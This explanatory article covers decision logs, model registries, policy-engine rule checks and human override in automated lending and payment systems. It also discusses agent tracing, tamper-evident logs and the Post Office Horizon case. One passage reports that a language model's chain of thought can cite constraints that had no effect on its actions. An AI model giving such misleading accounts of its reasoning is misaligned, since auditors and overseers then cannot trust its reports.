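# Decision logs, model registries, rule checks and human override in automated decision systems

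## What are the four tools, and what is each for?

An automated decision system is software that makes or largely determines decisions about people or transactions. Governments and companies use such systems to award benefits, grant credit, handle immigration cases and screen job applicants. An organisation that uses one must still answer for its decisions when a customer complains or a regulator visits. Four tools help it do this: a log of every decision, a register of model versions, a layer of explicit rules that can stop an output before it takes effect, and a person with the power to overrule the system.

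Most definitions of automated decision systems include some decisions in which a person takes part. *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making* (Cobbe, Lee and Singh, 2021) covers any process in which software either makes the decision or produces information on which a person wholly or partly bases it. By that definition, a bank employee who decides on a loan after an algorithm has assessed the customer's creditworthiness, an example from *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025), is part of an automated decision system. *Artificial intelligence, human rights, democracy, and the rule of law* (2021), a primer, also counts both software that augments human decisions and software that replaces them. The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, is narrower and reserves its stricter standards for decisions that software makes alone and that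 have legal or similarly significant effects. The wide definition is better for questions of accountability, because when an employee nearly always follows the score, the software effectively makes the decision.

### Fixed rules, scoring models and agents

According to *Human-centred explanation of rule-based decision-making systems in the legal domain* (2023), governments began to automate decisions in the mid-1980s, often with rules that programmers derived from legislation. These systems apply explicit conditions. For example, a rule might pay a set amount to a household with two children and an income below a threshold. The same facts always give the same result, and anyone who can read the rules can check it by hand.

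A scoring model turns facts about a case into a number, such as a probability of default. *Scoring and Modeling* (2024), a chapter of the US Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation's manual for examiners of credit card lending, describes the traditional way to build one. The developers take a sample of past applicants, normally at least 1,000 who repaid, 1,000 who did not and about 750 whom the bank turned away. They look for characteristics that separate good accounts from bad ones, such as current debts or time with the same employer, and assign points to each answer. An applicant's score is the total of these points. The score alone only ranks people by risk, so developers convert it into a probability by comparing it with the default rates the bank has observed, a step called calibration. The bank then picks a cut-off beyond which it will not lend. This is a business choice informed by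 the statistics, in which the bank weighs the revenue from extra approvals against the extra losses. Many newer scoring models use machine learning, and their formulas can be too intricate for a person to follow.

An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools such as databases or payment systems. When told to process an application, it works out for itself what to look up, whom to write to and when to stop. Rules written for older systems may already apply to agents. Canada's federal directive on automated decisions covers any system that assists or replaces an official's judgment, and *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) suggests that this may include an agent that delegates work or makes transactions.

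US bank regulators now make similar distinctions. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued jointly with two other agencies in April 2026, defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce estimates. That definition excludes rule-based software that doesn't apply such theories, and a footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are novel and rapidly evolving. The guidance, which is not binding, therefore covers scoring models, and banks must decide for themselves what controls their rules and agents need.

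Solozobov (2026), in *Governed Auditable Decisioning Under Uncertainty*, says that production systems that make decisions about risk most often combine a scoring model with fixed rules.

### What each tool is for

A decision log is an ordered collection of decision records. Each record stores the inputs to one decision, the model and rule versions, the output, any human action, and the time. Auditors use the log to find out what happened.

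A model registry is a catalogue that gives each model version a fixed identity and records its origin, tests, approval and deployment. It shows which version produced an output. According to the FDIC manual, models lose predictive power when the economy shifts or the bank enters new markets, and the bank then adjusts or replaces them, so a log entry that names only "the credit model" may refer to a version the bank stopped using two years ago.

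A rule check, which some writers call a symbolic validation layer, tests a proposed output or action against explicit logical rules before it takes effect. A policy engine runs the check by evaluating versioned, machine-readable rules, and returns one of three results: allow, deny or refer to a person. The check establishes whether the rules permitted the output. It uses the same kind of logic as a fixed-rule system, but it only limits what another component may do and leaves the rest of the decision to that component.

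An override is a human action that changes, blocks or replaces the system's output. It concerns who could have stopped the decision. Lenders have long dealt with overrides. OCC's *Credit Scoring Models* (1997), a bulletin from the US regulator of national banks, told managers to review the outcomes of overridden cases and listed excessive overrides among the misuses that examiners had found. Whether a person gets the chance to intervene depends on the autonomy level, which is the chosen division of work between system and person. *Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (2026) proposes setting that level for a bank's agents by the amount of money, the risk and whether the bank can reverse the action.

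The log and the registry let someone examine a decision afterwards without changing it. The rule check and the override can change the outcome, but an auditor will know they did only if the log recorded them.

All four tools have older roots. Decision logs descend from the audit trails used in computer security and in accounting, where they tie summary ledger entries to the transactions behind them. Rule checks come from the business-rule software that companies adopted to automate large numbers of decisions. Model registries grew out of banks' model inventories. FDIC's *Model Governance* (2005) recommended these inventories to institutions of any size, and the Federal Reserve and OCC's *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2011) called for each bank to keep a firm-wide one. Human override belongs to a branch of engineering called supervisory control, which *Research and Modeling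 of Supervisory Control Behavior* (Sheridan and Hennessy, 1984) defines as the human work of initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

### A loan application

An invented example shows how the tools work together. A person applies to a bank for a 12,000-euro loan. The bank's scoring model, version 3.2, gives a default probability of 0.18. If the model is well calibrated, about 18 in every 100 applicants with this score would fail to repay. The bank refuses applicants above 0.15, so the system proposes a refusal. Before the refusal goes out, a policy engine checks it against the bank's rules. One rule forbids automatic refusal when the income data are over 90 days old. This applicant's data are 120 days old, so the engine returns "refer" and the case goes to a caseworker, who sees a new payslip and approves the loan.

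Now suppose that a year later the borrower stops paying, and an internal auditor wants to know why the bank lent money to someone whom its own model would have turned down. The log gives the auditor the sequence of events: a score of 0.18, a proposed refusal, a referral, an approval, each with its time. The version number leads to the registry, where the auditor can see what data the developers used for version 3.2, which tests it passed, who approved it and when it went live, even if the bank has since moved on to another version. The result of the rule check accounts for the detour. Without the 90-day rule the refusal would have gone out on old data and no one would have looked at the payslip. The override, finally, identifies the person who took the decision and the evidence that person had. (Had the caseworker looked at the payslip and confirmed the refusal, there would have been a human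 review but no override.)

All this assumes that the auditor can link the records, which is often the hard part. Solozobov (2026), in *Decision Trace Schema for Governance Evidence in Real-Time Risk Systems*, points out that machine learning software, policy engines and system monitoring each produce separate traces, that governance frameworks prescribe what to record but not in what format, and that nothing obliges an organisation to join these layers at the moment of decision. A survey of more than 25 existing formats for recording automated decisions found none that covered all the layers. In the loan case, the score might be in one system, the referral in a second and the caseworker's note in a third. Without a shared case number, the auditor could not show that the approval was a response to this particular referral.

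### Why a record is not an explanation

Even if the bank has solved that problem and holds a complete record of the loan, the record does not explain why the model produced 0.18. It contains the income figure that went into the model and the probability that came out, but not how the income affected the probability. The old income figure may have pushed the applicant over the limit, or the score might have been just as high with the new payslip. A record of events shows what happened, in what order, with which versions and on whose authority, whereas an explanation shows which facts led to this outcome rather than another, and how much each counted.

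If the bank feeds the stored inputs into version 3.2 again, it will get 0.18 again but still not know the cause. Solozobov observes that many logging systems hold enough data to repeat a decision but too little to judge whether the right data were available, whether the model suited the purpose, and whether the conditions for an override were met. In one of Solozobov's examples, a payment gets a fraud score of 0.72, passes because the threshold for review is 0.75, and later turns out to be fraudulent. The numbers show why the payment passed, but it takes further evidence to tell whether the model scored it badly or the threshold was wrong for that type of payment. The bank would need further evidence about its 0.15 too.

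A record of the decision process can be as valuable as an explanation of the model, because it can show what the explanation leaves out. Cobbe and colleagues argue that problems with a decision often start outside the model, in the purpose for which an organisation uses it or in the assumptions of the people around it. Even a perfect explanation of how version 3.2 arrived at 0.18 would omit the 90-day rule, the referral and the caseworker, which together determined what happened to the applicant. Among the sources of opacity they list is unwitting opacity, which arises when those responsible don't think to record something relevant. Good records remedy this, but they can't remove intrinsic opacity, which comes from the mismatch between a model's mathematics and the way people reason.

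How much a log entry differs from an explanation depends on the kind of system. With fixed rules, they are almost the same. For example, the log entry "The data were 120 days old, the limit is 90, so the case went to a person" fully explains the referral. Even so, the applicant may not get to see it in a usable form. The 2023 paper on rule-based systems found that tools for building them often lack adequate means of explanation. Its remedy was to let people question the system and trace the answers back to the legislation. The researchers tried this on the Dutch tax administration's system for calculating interest.

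Scoring models widen the gap between what a log records and why a decision was made, though some widen it more than others. In a traditional scorecard, anyone with access can see how many points an applicant lost for a short time in the job. A complex learned model provides no such list, so the record covers, as Solozobov puts it, the authorisation structure around the output and not the model's internal reasoning. There is a similar gap with the caseworker, because the log can show that a person approved the loan after opening a payslip, but not whether they weighed the evidence or just clicked through.

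Agents make both the record and the explanation harder to get. If an agent had handled the loan, it might have fetched the credit file, noticed the old income data, asked the applicant for a payslip and approved the request. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) holds that such a system's actions need explaining as well as its predictions: which instruction the agent acted on, which source it used and what permission it had. An ordinary activity log would list the calls to the credit file and the payment system. But Solozobov notes that the grounds on which the agent was entitled to make those calls are in prompts and working text that many systems discard when the task ends. The bank also cannot count on getting the same steps by running the agent again, because a language model usually picks its words partly at random and may act differently the next time.

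Solozobov has tried to quantify part of this. The method takes six groups of properties that a useful decision record should have and counts how many a system supplies without added instruments. Fixed rules supply five of the six, a scoring model combined with rules supplies three, a scoring model with a human reviewer supplies one, and agents supply none. Giving half credit for partial coverage leaves the order unchanged. The ratings are Solozobov's judgments, not measurements of working systems, and the zero applies only to set-ups in which one language model divides a job among several others, so a single agent with a few fixed tools might do better. The one group that a scoring model with a human reviewer supplies is the decision logic, which earns full marks because the bank can store the formula and run it again, whether or not anyone can understand it. The figures therefore measure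 how good a record one can expect, and they understate how much explanation is missing for complex scoring models.

Unlike a scoring model, an agent leaves a chain of thought, the text it writes while working towards an answer. Solozobov warns that a language model can cite constraints that had no effect on what it did, and would accept this apparent explanation as evidence only where independent checks on the agent's actions support it.

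## What must the record of one decision contain?

Most organisations already own software that collects much of what a decision record must contain, but this information is scattered across separate systems because each one collects only what its own users need.

### What existing formats record and omit

MLflow, a tool for managing machine learning projects, organises its data around runs. A run is one execution of data science code, usually to train a model. MLflow stores the run's parameters, start and end times, performance figures and output files, such as the model's weights. In the loan case from the previous section, these records would show the auditor how the bank made version 3.2 of its credit model, but they would contain nothing about the applicant, who applied after the run had finished.

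The format closest to a decision record comes from Open Policy Agent, an open-source policy engine. According to *Decision Logs* in its documentation, each entry contains a unique decision number, the policy the calling program asked about, the input, the result, the time and the revision of the rule set. An entry can also preserve the answers the engine fetched from outside sources, so that someone can repeat the evaluation later under the same conditions. For the loan, the entry would show that a particular revision of the 90-day rule returned "refer". The input is whatever the calling program sends, so it might include the score of 0.18. But the format has no field for the model version or for what the caseworker did next.

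OpenTelemetry, an open standard for monitoring software, records a request's path through a company's systems as timed steps, called spans, linked by identifiers. An engineer could see that the scoring service answered in 40 milliseconds and that the policy engine ran after it. This provides the linked sequence that the loan auditor lacked, but Solozobov points out that it shows how the system behaved, not whether the decision process was adequate.

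The World Wide Web Consortium's PROV model, a 2013 standard for describing where data came from, is more useful for recording responsibility. *Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (Akhtar and Freeman, 2026) explains its three building blocks: entities, such as documents; activities, such as reviewing a claim; and agents, which in PROV means any person or model responsible for something. In the loan case, the payslip is an entity, the review is an activity that used it, and the caseworker is the agent. PROV has no built-in way to state why someone acted, no field for an override and no measure of the decision's quality. A company also has to write software to produce the descriptions.

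Some of these tools can also leave gaps in the record. Open Policy Agent discards entries that exceed a rate limit the operator can set, and operators can write rules that leave out whole classes of decisions. MLflow's newer tracing feature for applications built on language models drops new traces when its queue is full, and the documentation gives an example of keeping only 10% of traces. A 10% sample is enough to find a slow server, but an auditor who needs the record of one particular loan decision would have a 90% chance of not finding it.

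### The Decision Event Schema

In April 2026 Solozobov proposed the Decision Event Schema, a format that would hold everything in one record per decision. A schema is a template that a computer can check records against. It defines which fields exist, which are mandatory and what values they can take. Solozobov's schema has six groups of fields, each paired with a way records tend to decay. It is one researcher's proposal, and Solozobov assessed it by comparing it with other formats and estimating its speed from other people's benchmarks, without deploying it.

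The context group identifies the decision, states what triggered it and lists the inputs. For each input, it records the source, the version and either the value or a hash, which is a short code computed from the value. If the bank stores only a hash of the applicant's income, an auditor who has the original figure can confirm that the model used it, but once the bank has deleted the figure, nobody can tell what it was. For inputs that auditors may need to read, Solozobov suggests encrypting the values with a separate key for each person, so that the bank can erase someone's data by destroying their key. Context decays by going stale, which means that the logged inputs no longer match what the system used.

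The logic group contains the rules the system evaluated, the model's identifier and output, the method for combining them, and the final result. This group becomes misleading when developers change the live system without updating how the log represents it.

Solozobov puts links to other systems in their own group, called the decision boundary. It records the earlier decisions that fed into this one, the systems that will use the result, and what happens if a connection fails. If the policy engine goes down, for example, the bank might hold all loans or let them through. As companies add connections, their logs tend to cover a smaller share of them. Solozobov found precedents in the literature for the other five groups but none for this one.

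Quality indicators help a reader judge how far to trust the decision. They include the model's confidence, the date of its last calibration, the share of expected inputs that arrived, the age of the oldest input and the level of risk. Organisations under pressure stop maintaining these indicators.

The override record contains the person's pseudonym and role, what the system would have decided, what the person decided instead, the reason, and the time between the two decisions. An override after three seconds may suggest that the person did not read the file. Override records usually fail because overrides become so normal that nobody reviews them.

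The time data include a timestamp, a sequence number, a retention period and a hash chain, which ties each record to the one before it so that later changes are detectable. The outcome is often known only long after the decision. In the loan case, the borrower stopped paying a year later. The bank can't add this to the old record without breaking the chain, so it creates a new record that refers to the old decision number.

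Solozobov concedes that the schema's fields would drift like any other documentation. A caseworker who must give a reason for every override can type "OK" each time, and the record will still be formally complete.

### A record for the loan

Every record must contain ten fields: the schema version, the decision number, the decision type, the type of logic, the output, whether an override occurred, the timestamp, the sequence number, the hash chain entry and the evidence tier, which indicates how complete the record is. After an override, the record must also contain the original output, the new output, the time, the person and the reason. A shortened record for the loan, with some further invented details, might look like this.

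| Group | Field | Entry | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|---|
| General | Schema version | 0.3.0 | Always |
| Context | Decision number | L-20417 | Always |
| Context | Decision type | Loan application | Always |
| Context | Inputs | Income from customer file, 120 days old; new payslip from applicant | No |
| Logic | Logic type | Hybrid (model and rules) | Always |
| Logic | Model result | Credit model 3.2: default probability 0.18 | In fuller records |
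| Logic | Rule results | Above 0.15, so refuse; income data over 90 days old, so refer | In fuller records |
| Logic | Output | Approve | Always |
| Boundary | Next system | Loan payments | No |
| Quality | Risk level | Medium | In fuller records |
| Override | Override occurred | Yes | Always |
| Override | Original and new output | Refuse; approve | After an override |
| Override | Person and reason | Caseworker 0383; "new payslip confirms income" | After an override |
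| Override | Time of override | 3 March 2026, 11:52 | After an override |
| Time | Timestamp | 3 March 2026, 11:52 | Always |
| Time | Sequence number | 88412 | Always |
| Time | Hash chain | Codes for this record and the previous one | Always |
| Time | Evidence tier | Full | Always |

The schema doesn't quite fit even this simple case, because it has one slot for the original output and the bank's system produced two results, a proposed refusal and a referral. Here the refusal fills the slot and the referral appears among the rule results.

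A more serious problem arises if the caseworker reads the payslip and confirms the refusal. The override field then contains "no", and the schema does not require the caseworker's name or reasons, so an applicant who appealed might find no evidence that anyone had looked at the file. The bank could solve this by logging the review as a separate human decision, for which the schema always requires a name and a reason.

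Akhtar and Freeman propose a more detailed record of human review. In one of their invented examples, language-model agents argue about why an air-conditioning unit failed. One argument for a faulty sensor cites a service bulletin. The reviewer rejects it because the bulletin does not cover this unit's serial number, and adds a technician's note that replacing the sensor had not helped. The leading explanation changes from the sensor to a loose mechanical linkage. The record keeps the rejected argument, the reason for rejecting it and the scores before and after, so an auditor can see what the reviewer checked. This record is only a proposal. Their working demonstration covers a simpler task and still overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time.

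### Why organisations keep full records only for some decisions

Solozobov defines three evidence tiers. Every decision gets at least a lightweight record, which contains little more than the ten mandatory fields and takes up an estimated 200 to 500 bytes. Decisions that cross some threshold of risk or doubt get a "sampled" record, which adds the inputs, a shortened account of the logic and the main quality indicators, and takes up 2 to 5 kilobytes. High-stakes or unusual decisions get a full record, which covers all six groups and takes up 5 to 20 kilobytes.

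Whether a company needs tiers depends on how many decisions it records. A bank that decides 1,000 loan applications a day would fill about 7 gigabytes a year with full records of 20 kilobytes each, which costs almost nothing to store. A payment company that approves 5,000 transactions a second would fill 8.6 terabytes a day with records of that size, or about 216 gigabytes a day with 500-byte records.

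Protecting each record against tampering can also limit how fast the system runs. Solozobov collected measurements from existing secure logs. Custos, which runs inside a protected area of the processor, handled over a million events per second and slowed demanding workloads by 2% to 7%. A log built on a private blockchain managed 3,000 to 3,500 transactions per second. Most of these systems store small entries, however. Solozobov estimates that lightweight records would cut their throughput by a factor of 2 to 5 and full records by a factor of 10 to 50, which would make full records impractical above roughly 100,000 decisions per second even with the fastest methods. These estimates are extrapolations that nobody has yet checked against a working version of the schema.

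For loans and benefits, then, there is little technical reason to keep less than a full record, although privacy may be a reason to limit what goes into it. The tiers make sense for card payments, but the system has to choose the tier when it makes the decision, before anyone knows which decisions were wrong. The fraudulent payment from the previous section, for example, scored just below the threshold for review. If the system treated it as routine, its lightweight record would show that it passed, but not the score or the threshold. The "sampled" tier doesn't help, because despite its name it consists of decisions that the system flagged. A company could also keep full records for a random sample of routine decisions. It could then estimate how often such errors happen, though it still couldn't reconstruct most of them.

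Even a full record only shows what the system received. In Solozobov's follow-up paper, a payment that should score 0.85 scores 0.62 because the customer's transaction history is out of date, so it passes without review. Every field in its record may be filled in correctly, and the record looks just like that of a harmless payment. To find the error, an investigator would need to learn that the payment was fraudulent and compare the logged inputs with the original data.

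### What a neural network cannot fill in

A fixed-rule system can fill in the logic group accurately and completely by listing each rule it evaluated, in order, with the rule's version and whether the facts matched. If the rules changed the outcome, the list shows where.

The record of a neural network's decision can include the network's identifier, a hash of its inputs, its output and a confidence score. It cannot include a list of rules, because the network does not apply any in a form that a log could capture. It also cannot accurately list the alternatives considered, for which the schema has an optional field. A network that sorts applicants into three risk classes does assign a number to each class, but Solozobov notes that such networks have no separate representation of alternatives. The confidence score is easy to log but can mislead without calibration, so the schema has a field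 for the calibration date.

Solozobov's two papers disagree about how serious this is. The first says that ordinary logging cannot fill the context and logic groups for a neural network, although a later table in the same paper gives full marks for metadata. The follow-up gives the logic of a scoring model full marks because the bank can rerun it. The papers disagree because "logic" can mean either the model's weights or the reasons for its decision. An auditor can get the weights needed to confirm that the bank used version 3.2, but the record doesn't contain the reasons a refused applicant needs.

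A bank might try to fill the gap with the output of an explanation tool, such as a finding that a short time in the job lowered the applicant's score. This output is an estimate, because such tools approximate the model's behaviour from outside. If the bank stores it, it should use a separate field and include the tool's name and version, so that nobody later mistakes the estimate for a rule that the system applied.

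### Agents turn the record into a graph

If an agent handles the loan, it may call the language model separately for each step, such as searching the bank's lending policy or fetching the credit file. The result of one step becomes part of the input to the next, so the approval has no single set of inputs and no single moment of decision. An accurate record is a graph, in which each step is a point and arrows show how the steps connect.

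The record should show both the order of the steps and their dependence, meaning which earlier results each step relied on. According to auditable's *Architecture*, the documentation of a software library for logging agent runs, the library stores these as separate sets of arrows. The order is easy to read from a log, but dependence is harder to establish, because an agent that opened the credit file before it approved the loan may not have used it. The library therefore labels each dependence arrow "observed" if the log shows one step writing data that a later step read, "declared" if a plan or record included the connection, or "inferred" if the connection is only the software's assumption. "Inferred" is the default when there is no better evidence.

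The labels affect what an investigator can conclude. If the payslip turns out to be forged, the bank can follow the arrows from it to see which later steps it may have affected. Observed arrows mean that the forged data did reach those steps, while inferred arrows may lead to every step that came afterwards. Even an observed arrow doesn't prove that the payslip changed the outcome, and the documentation states that such an arrow is not a precise causal claim.

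Solozobov did not design the Decision Event Schema for systems with open-ended output, though its links to earlier decisions could represent part of such a graph. The follow-up paper only sketches an extension in which every agent records the task it received, the constraints it checked, the work it passed on and the result, with shared identifiers linking the records. The extension depends on cooperation from every participant. When part of the work goes to another company's model, the bank can log what it sent and received but can't make the vendor disclose what happened in between.

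Engineers can use OpenTelemetry's conventions to trace agents. *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* covers whole agent runs, and *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* covers single model calls, document searches and tool calls. They include fields for the agent's name and version, a conversation ID, the model the program requested and the model that answered, which may be a more specific version. Other fields hold the amount of text in the input and output, and settings such as temperature, which controls how random the output is. For tool calls, the conventions recommend recording the tool's name.

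By default, these fields leave out the content. Instructions, messages to and from the model, the arguments and results of tool calls, search queries and lists of retrieved documents are optional. In the loan case, a default trace would show that the agent called a tool named "credit file" and later one named "approve loan", but not whose file it opened, what the file contained or how much money it approved. Even with the optional fields on, the entry for a retrieved document need only contain an identifier and a relevance score, so if the bank later edits its lending policy, the trace alone may not show which version the agent read.

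OpenTelemetry says it set these defaults because the content is often sensitive and large, and storing it can be expensive or conflict with regulation. For live systems where volume or privacy is a concern, it recommends keeping the content in separate storage, with its own access controls, and putting a reference in the trace. As of April 2026 the conventions had no agreed way to write such a reference, so each organisation had to invent one. *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* (Wang, 2026), a software vendor's blog post, reports that the conventions moved to a separate repository in June, still had "Development" status, and had no official release as of 21 August. An organisation that adopts them should therefore log which version it used.

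The storage problem gets worse as runs get longer, because each model call usually receives the whole history so far. Suppose an agent makes 30 calls and each adds 2,000 tokens (words or word fragments) to the history. The full inputs of all 30 calls would total 930,000 tokens, or about 3.7 megabytes at four bytes per token. Storing each piece of text once and referring to it afterwards would take about 240 kilobytes. Both figures are well above Solozobov's 20 kilobytes for a full record of a conventional decision.

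Delay seems less of a problem, at least for logging actions. Faramesh, a system that checks and logs each action an agent proposes, takes a median of 2.24 milliseconds to authorise one, according to figures Solozobov collected, while a call to a language model often takes seconds. But Faramesh omits the agent's reasoning by design, so its figure excludes the time needed to store prompts, documents and working text. MLflow avoids most of the delay by writing traces in the background, but this means it can lose some of them when the system is busy. An organisation that needs a record of every decision would have to make the agent wait for the log to confirm the entry, at least before actions such as paying out a loan.

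## How can an outsider tell that a log is complete and unaltered?

The bank that keeps the loan log can also edit it. If a borrower sues or a regulator asks for the file, an employee might change an approval into a refusal or delete the record. Cryptography can expose most such changes, but usually only if someone outside the bank holds evidence that the bank can't alter.

### Hash chains

A cryptographic hash function turns an input into a short code called a hash. SHA-256, a common one, produces 64 characters whether the input is one word or a whole customer file. The same input always gives the same hash, a tiny change to the input gives a completely different one, and nobody knows a practical way to find two inputs with the same hash.

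In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's code from that entry's content and the previous entry's code. Here are three entries from the bank's log, with invented codes shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Code of previous entry | Own code |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | L-20416: refuse | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | L-20417: approve | 7c1e | b94a |
| 3 | L-20418: refuse | b94a | 3f08 |

To write entry 2, the software joins "L-20417: approve" to 7c1e and hashes the result, which gives b94a. It then copies b94a into entry 3 and hashes it with that entry's content to get 3f08.

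Suppose an employee later changes entry 2 to "refuse", and the altered entry hashes to, say, d215. Even if the employee replaces entry 2's stored code with d215, entry 3 still contains the old code, b94a, so the two don't match. Putting d215 into entry 3 changes entry 3's own code, which then no longer matches the one stored in entry 4, and so on to the end of the log.

On its own, a hash chain can reveal accidental changes and careless tampering, but not careful tampering. Computing a hash requires no secret, so an employee who can write to the log can change entry 2, quickly recompute every later hash and leave a chain with no visible break.

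### Signatures, published digests and Merkle trees

Digital signatures make forgery harder. The logging software signs each entry with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. An intruder without the private key can't sign a false or altered entry. The bank can, because it has the key. But if the bank gives each applicant a signed copy of the decision at the time, it can't later deny having issued it. Signatures are optional in the Decision Event Schema.

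To keep the bank from rewriting its log without being detected, someone else must hold a copy of the latest code, often called a digest. If the bank sends 3f08 to its regulator on Monday evening and rewrites entry 2 on Tuesday, the new code for entry 3 will no longer match 3f08. The digest reveals nothing about the applicants, and a single digest covers all the entries up to that point. The bank can still rewrite Monday's entries on Monday afternoon, before it sends the digest, so the interval between digests determines how long it has to make undetected changes.

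A borrower may also want to check that the record the bank showed them is the one in the official log. With a hash chain, they would need every later entry up to the published digest, and those entries contain other people's data. A Merkle tree avoids this by hashing entries in pairs. With four entries, the software hashes the codes of entries 1 and 2 together, does the same for entries 3 and 4, and then hashes the two results together. The bank publishes the final code, called the root. To prove that entry 2 is in the log, the bank gives the borrower that entry, the code of entry 1 and the combined code of entries 3 and 4. The borrower can then compute the root and compare it with the published one. For a log of about a million entries, the proof contains 20 codes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256.

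Such checks are fast. Solozobov cites a logging system for medical AI that combines a hash chain with a Merkle tree and verifies an event in a median of 3.2 milliseconds.

### What a valid log can still hide

None of these methods shows that an entry was true when the software wrote it, so a valid log can still contain a wrong income figure.

A hash chain can't show that the bank logged every decision. An agent might reach the payment system without going through the log, and the chain would have no gap because the missing entry was never part of it. Sequence numbers help only if the system assigns them before the point where an entry could go missing. A better test is to compare the log with records that someone else keeps. If the bank's payment provider shows 1,000 loans paid out and the log contains 997 approvals, three loans need explaining. Signed copies of decisions also help, since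 an applicant who has one can prove that the log lacks a matching entry.

The end of a log is also vulnerable. If an employee deletes entry 3 from the example, entries 1 and 2 still form a valid chain. To detect the deletion, an auditor must get the latest code or the expected number of entries from another source.

### Protecting entries written before a break-in

An intruder who takes over the logging machine may find its keys and use them to forge old entries. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) presents an influential design that prevents this. Its central property is forward integrity, which means that entries written before a break-in stay protected after it. Schneier and Kelsey's earlier version, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, sets out the steps of the design.

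The logging machine shares a secret starting key, A₀, with a trusted computer elsewhere. It uses the key to compute an authentication code for the first entry, which nobody without the key could produce. It then hashes the key to get the next one, A₁, and permanently deletes A₀. It repeats this after every entry, so Aⱼ₊₁ = H(Aⱼ), where H is the hash function. An intruder who arrives after entry 500 finds only the key for entry 501. Because nobody can feasibly run the hash backwards, the intruder can't recover the key for entry 300 or forge a valid code for that entry. The trusted computer still has A₀, so it can derive all the keys and check the whole log.

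The design also helps reveal deleted or shortened logs. The machine registers each new log with the trusted computer, so an intruder can't delete the whole file and pretend it never existed. When the log ends normally, the machine writes a closing entry and deletes the last key. If the closing entry is missing, someone may have cut the log short.

Schneier and Kelsey point out that after a break-in, the machine will log whatever the intruder wants. Cryptography can't prevent deletion, and the trusted computer discovers it only when the two machines next communicate. A careful intruder might leave the old entries alone, keep logging as normal, and fake evidence of an attack hours after the real one, so investigators can't be sure when the log stopped being reliable. *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), by Travis H., quotes an email in which Kelsey says such logs work only if the machine is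 recording truthfully when it writes each entry.

The design therefore protects a bank's log much better against hackers than against the bank itself. If the bank runs both computers, it has A₀ and can rebuild the log as it likes, so an outside auditor should run the trusted computer. Even then, everyone else must trust the auditor, because anyone who can check the codes can also forge them. *BAF and FI-BAF* (Yavuz, Ning and Reiter, 2012) proposes forward-secure schemes that anyone can verify. Schneier and Kelsey suggested spreading trust by having several machines write their latest codes into one another's logs, so that a forger would have to alter all the logs.

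### Permanent logs and the right to erasure

Under the GDPR, people can sometimes require an organisation to delete their data, with exceptions such as when it needs the data for a legal claim. If the bank deletes a borrower's name from a chained entry, the entry no longer matches its code, so a lawful deletion looks like tampering. Solozobov lists the usual ways to avoid this: putting hashes of personal data in the log, storing the data elsewhere, and destroying encryption keys, as described earlier.

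A plain hash protects data poorly when there are few possible values. Someone who wants to know the income behind a hash can try every whole number of euros up to 200,000, which takes an ordinary computer less than a second. The bank can prevent this by adding a long random number to the income before hashing it, and deleting that number when the borrower asks for erasure. After that, an auditor can't confirm the income either.

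Storing the data outside the log allows it to be erased without breaking the chain, because the log holds only a hash and a reference. But the bank could delete embarrassing evidence and blame a privacy request, so it should log each erasure, including who approved it and why.

Destroying an encryption key spares the bank from having to find every copy of the log, which helps when there are many. But the bank must still find and destroy every copy of the key, including those in backups, and it can't prove to an outsider that none survives. The encrypted data also remain, and would become readable if someone broke the encryption. Whichever method the bank uses, the log still contains the case number, time and outcome, which may identify the borrower when combined with other records.

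### The Post Office Horizon case

In 2000 the British Post Office introduced an accounting system called Horizon across its branches, many of which were run by self-employed managers called subpostmasters. Fujitsu came to operate the system. Horizon calculated how much cash and stock each branch should hold, and if a branch had less, the Post Office held its manager responsible. Under the rules in force from 2005, managers had to pay any shortfall below £150, and could pay larger ones at once or ask for time to pay. Horizon had no way to record a dispute, and a manager who didn't complete the accounts couldn't trade in the next period.

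The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides* reports that courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015. The first volume of the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry's final report, which covers the human impact and compensation, found that the scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides. The inquiry has not yet published its detailed account of who knew what, and Williams (2026), in *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*, said in July that the other five volumes were still some months away.

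The most thorough published findings on the system itself are therefore still in Fraser's *Judgment (No.6) "Horizon Issues"* (2019), a High Court ruling on the managers' claim. Fraser found that the original Horizon, in use until 2010, was "not remotely robust" and that its successor, Horizon Online, was only slightly better in its first years. In 2003, for example, a manager tried to cancel a cash delivery of £13,910, and the system doubled it to £27,820 because the software added instead of subtracting. Programmers had introduced this bug while fixing another error. The Post Office's own expert accepted that there was strong evidence of at least 12 bugs that had caused lasting errors in branch accounts.

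Fujitsu staff could also insert, change or delete branch transactions without the manager's knowledge. *Database Security in Horizon Online* (Jenkins, 2017), a note by a Fujitsu engineer, stated that transactions inserted centrally into the old system would be clearly visible in any audit extract. At the trial, Fujitsu's witnesses accepted that some of these transactions would look as though the manager had made them. Nobody could establish how often staff had altered accounts. Fraser found that no logs of these privileged users existed before 2009, and that until July 2015 the logs recorded only when someone logged on and off. One powerful role was used 2,175 times between 2009 and 2019, with very little detail recorded about what it was used for.

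Yet Horizon Online had many of the protections described above. *Horizon Online Data Integrity* (Jenkins, 2015) reports that each branch terminal signed its messages and numbered them in sequence. Every night, software copied the day's messages to an audit system and sealed each file with a hash. When someone retrieved the data, the system checked the seals, signatures and numbering.

Fujitsu kept the seals on its own audit server, so outsiders had to trust that nobody had replaced both a file and its seal. A digest held by an outside party would have let them check, but it could not have protected messages before the nightly sealing. Jenkins describes how a privileged user could in theory read the data centre's signing key during the day, create a false terminal key and replace a whole session with forged messages. He calls this very difficult and says that records of privileged access would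 expose it. Before July 2015, however, those records covered only log-ons and log-offs, which Fraser considered plainly inadequate. Detailed logs of what privileged staff did, sent straight to an outside party, would have been a better safeguard.

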